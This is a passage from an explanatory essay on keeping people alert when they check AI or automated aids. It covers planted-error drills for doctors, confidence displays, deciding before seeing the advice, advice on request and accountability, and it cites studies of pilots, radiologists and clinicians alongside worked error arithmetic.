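Announcing the drills to staff does not make participation voluntary, though, because an employee who can refuse only by leaving the job hasn't freely consented. Patients would also need to be told separately. A hospital could inform them in a general notice and exclude the messages of anyone who objected, which would be simple if drills affected only one draft in 1,000. Reliable interception matters more than notifying patients, because a patient who knows about the drills can still be harmed by one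 that goes wrong.

Secret drills are much harder to justify. They might better show how doctors normally behave, but that advantage would last only until the first doctor to fail one told colleagues about it.

### Showing confidence case by case

An aid that shows how likely it is to be right in each case can direct people's checking without deceiving them. Similarly, the FAA's design standard already recommends that automation indicate when its data are uncertain or invalid.

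John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested such a display in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continual updates of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

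The result is encouraging because these were experienced pilots doing a realistic task. In the earlier icing study by Sarter and Schroeder, wrong advice left pilots worse off than no advice. A confidence display can prevent this only when the aid's confidence falls as it becomes less accurate, so it doesn't protect against errors the aid makes with high confidence.

Suppose an aid makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 40 of the errors. A user who checks only the marked cases and catches 80% of the errors in them would find 32 errors, but would miss the other 8 and the 10 in unmarked cases.

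| Cases checked | Errors caught | Confident errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 8 of 50 | 1.6 of 10 |
| 400 at random | 16 of 50 | 3.2 of 10 |
| The 200 marked as uncertain | 32 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

Here the user catches twice as many errors with the display as they would if planted errors led them to check twice as many cases at random. But the user also learns from the display to ignore the cases that the aid is sure about. A hospital that used such a display could concentrate its drills on those cases.

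More recent experiments suggest that how an aid presents its confidence matters. Traffic lights beside each recommendation helped the doctors who used ChatGPT-5.1, but Okamura and Yamada's participants largely ignored a permanent reliability gauge. Gaube and colleagues list valid confidence estimates among the cues that overseers need, but warn that transparency does not guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

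### A judgement before the advice

People who must record their own answer first can't use the aid's answer as a substitute for thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some decided before they saw a simulated AI's advice, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait for it. Together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which could make them hard to keep in use.

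Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded provisional findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not make them slower overall.

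How much users gain depends on how well they resolve disagreements with the AI. Suppose a recruiter is right in 72% of yes-or-no decisions and an AI is right in 85%, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, and suppose their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 35% of cases, and the AI will be right in 69% of those. To beat the AI alone, the recruiter has to resolve more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. In another 4% of cases both are wrong, and because they agree, the recruiter has no reason to look again.

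People sometimes settle disagreements badly. The medical students tested by Hayden and colleagues and the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments all answered first, but some still changed their answers for the worse.

Requiring a judgement first suits a radiologist or recruiter, who decides one case at a time. It doesn't suit a pilot or nurse who has to notice when a steady process goes wrong, because there is no particular moment to ask for a judgement.

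### Advice only on request

Letting users decide when to see the advice takes less of their time, because they can skip it in easy cases. But it depends on users knowing when they need help. The fact-checkers Agarwal and colleagues studied overrated their own information, and people like them might not ask for advice when they are confident but wrong.

Asking for advice doesn't ensure that people examine it carefully, either. Doctors in the Pakistani trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and errors planted in its advice still lowered their scores. The loss might have been larger if every doctor had seen the advice, but the trial had no such group for comparison.

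An alarm can't work only on request, since its purpose is to alert people who haven't thought to ask. A ward could still let the alarm sound automatically and have the aid show its explanation or suggested treatment on request.

### Accountability for accuracy

In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. But accountability made no significant difference in the study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that a researcher's instruction adds little.

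A manager who wants staff to check an aid therefore has to choose carefully what to hold them accountable for. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A doctor who must clear 60 drafts an hour has one minute for each, and making that doctor accountable for accuracy too would add pressure without giving them more time to check.

Accountability for accuracy also requires someone to know which decisions were right. Researchers know this in a simulator, but a hospital may not find out for months, if ever. The hospital could have a second doctor review a random sample of decisions, which involves no deception. But if 5% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer has to examine about 2,000 drafts to come across 100 errors, and will miss some of them. A hospital that plants 100 errors knows where they all are, so measuring a catch rate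 with planted errors takes much less work when natural errors are rare. The result applies only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.
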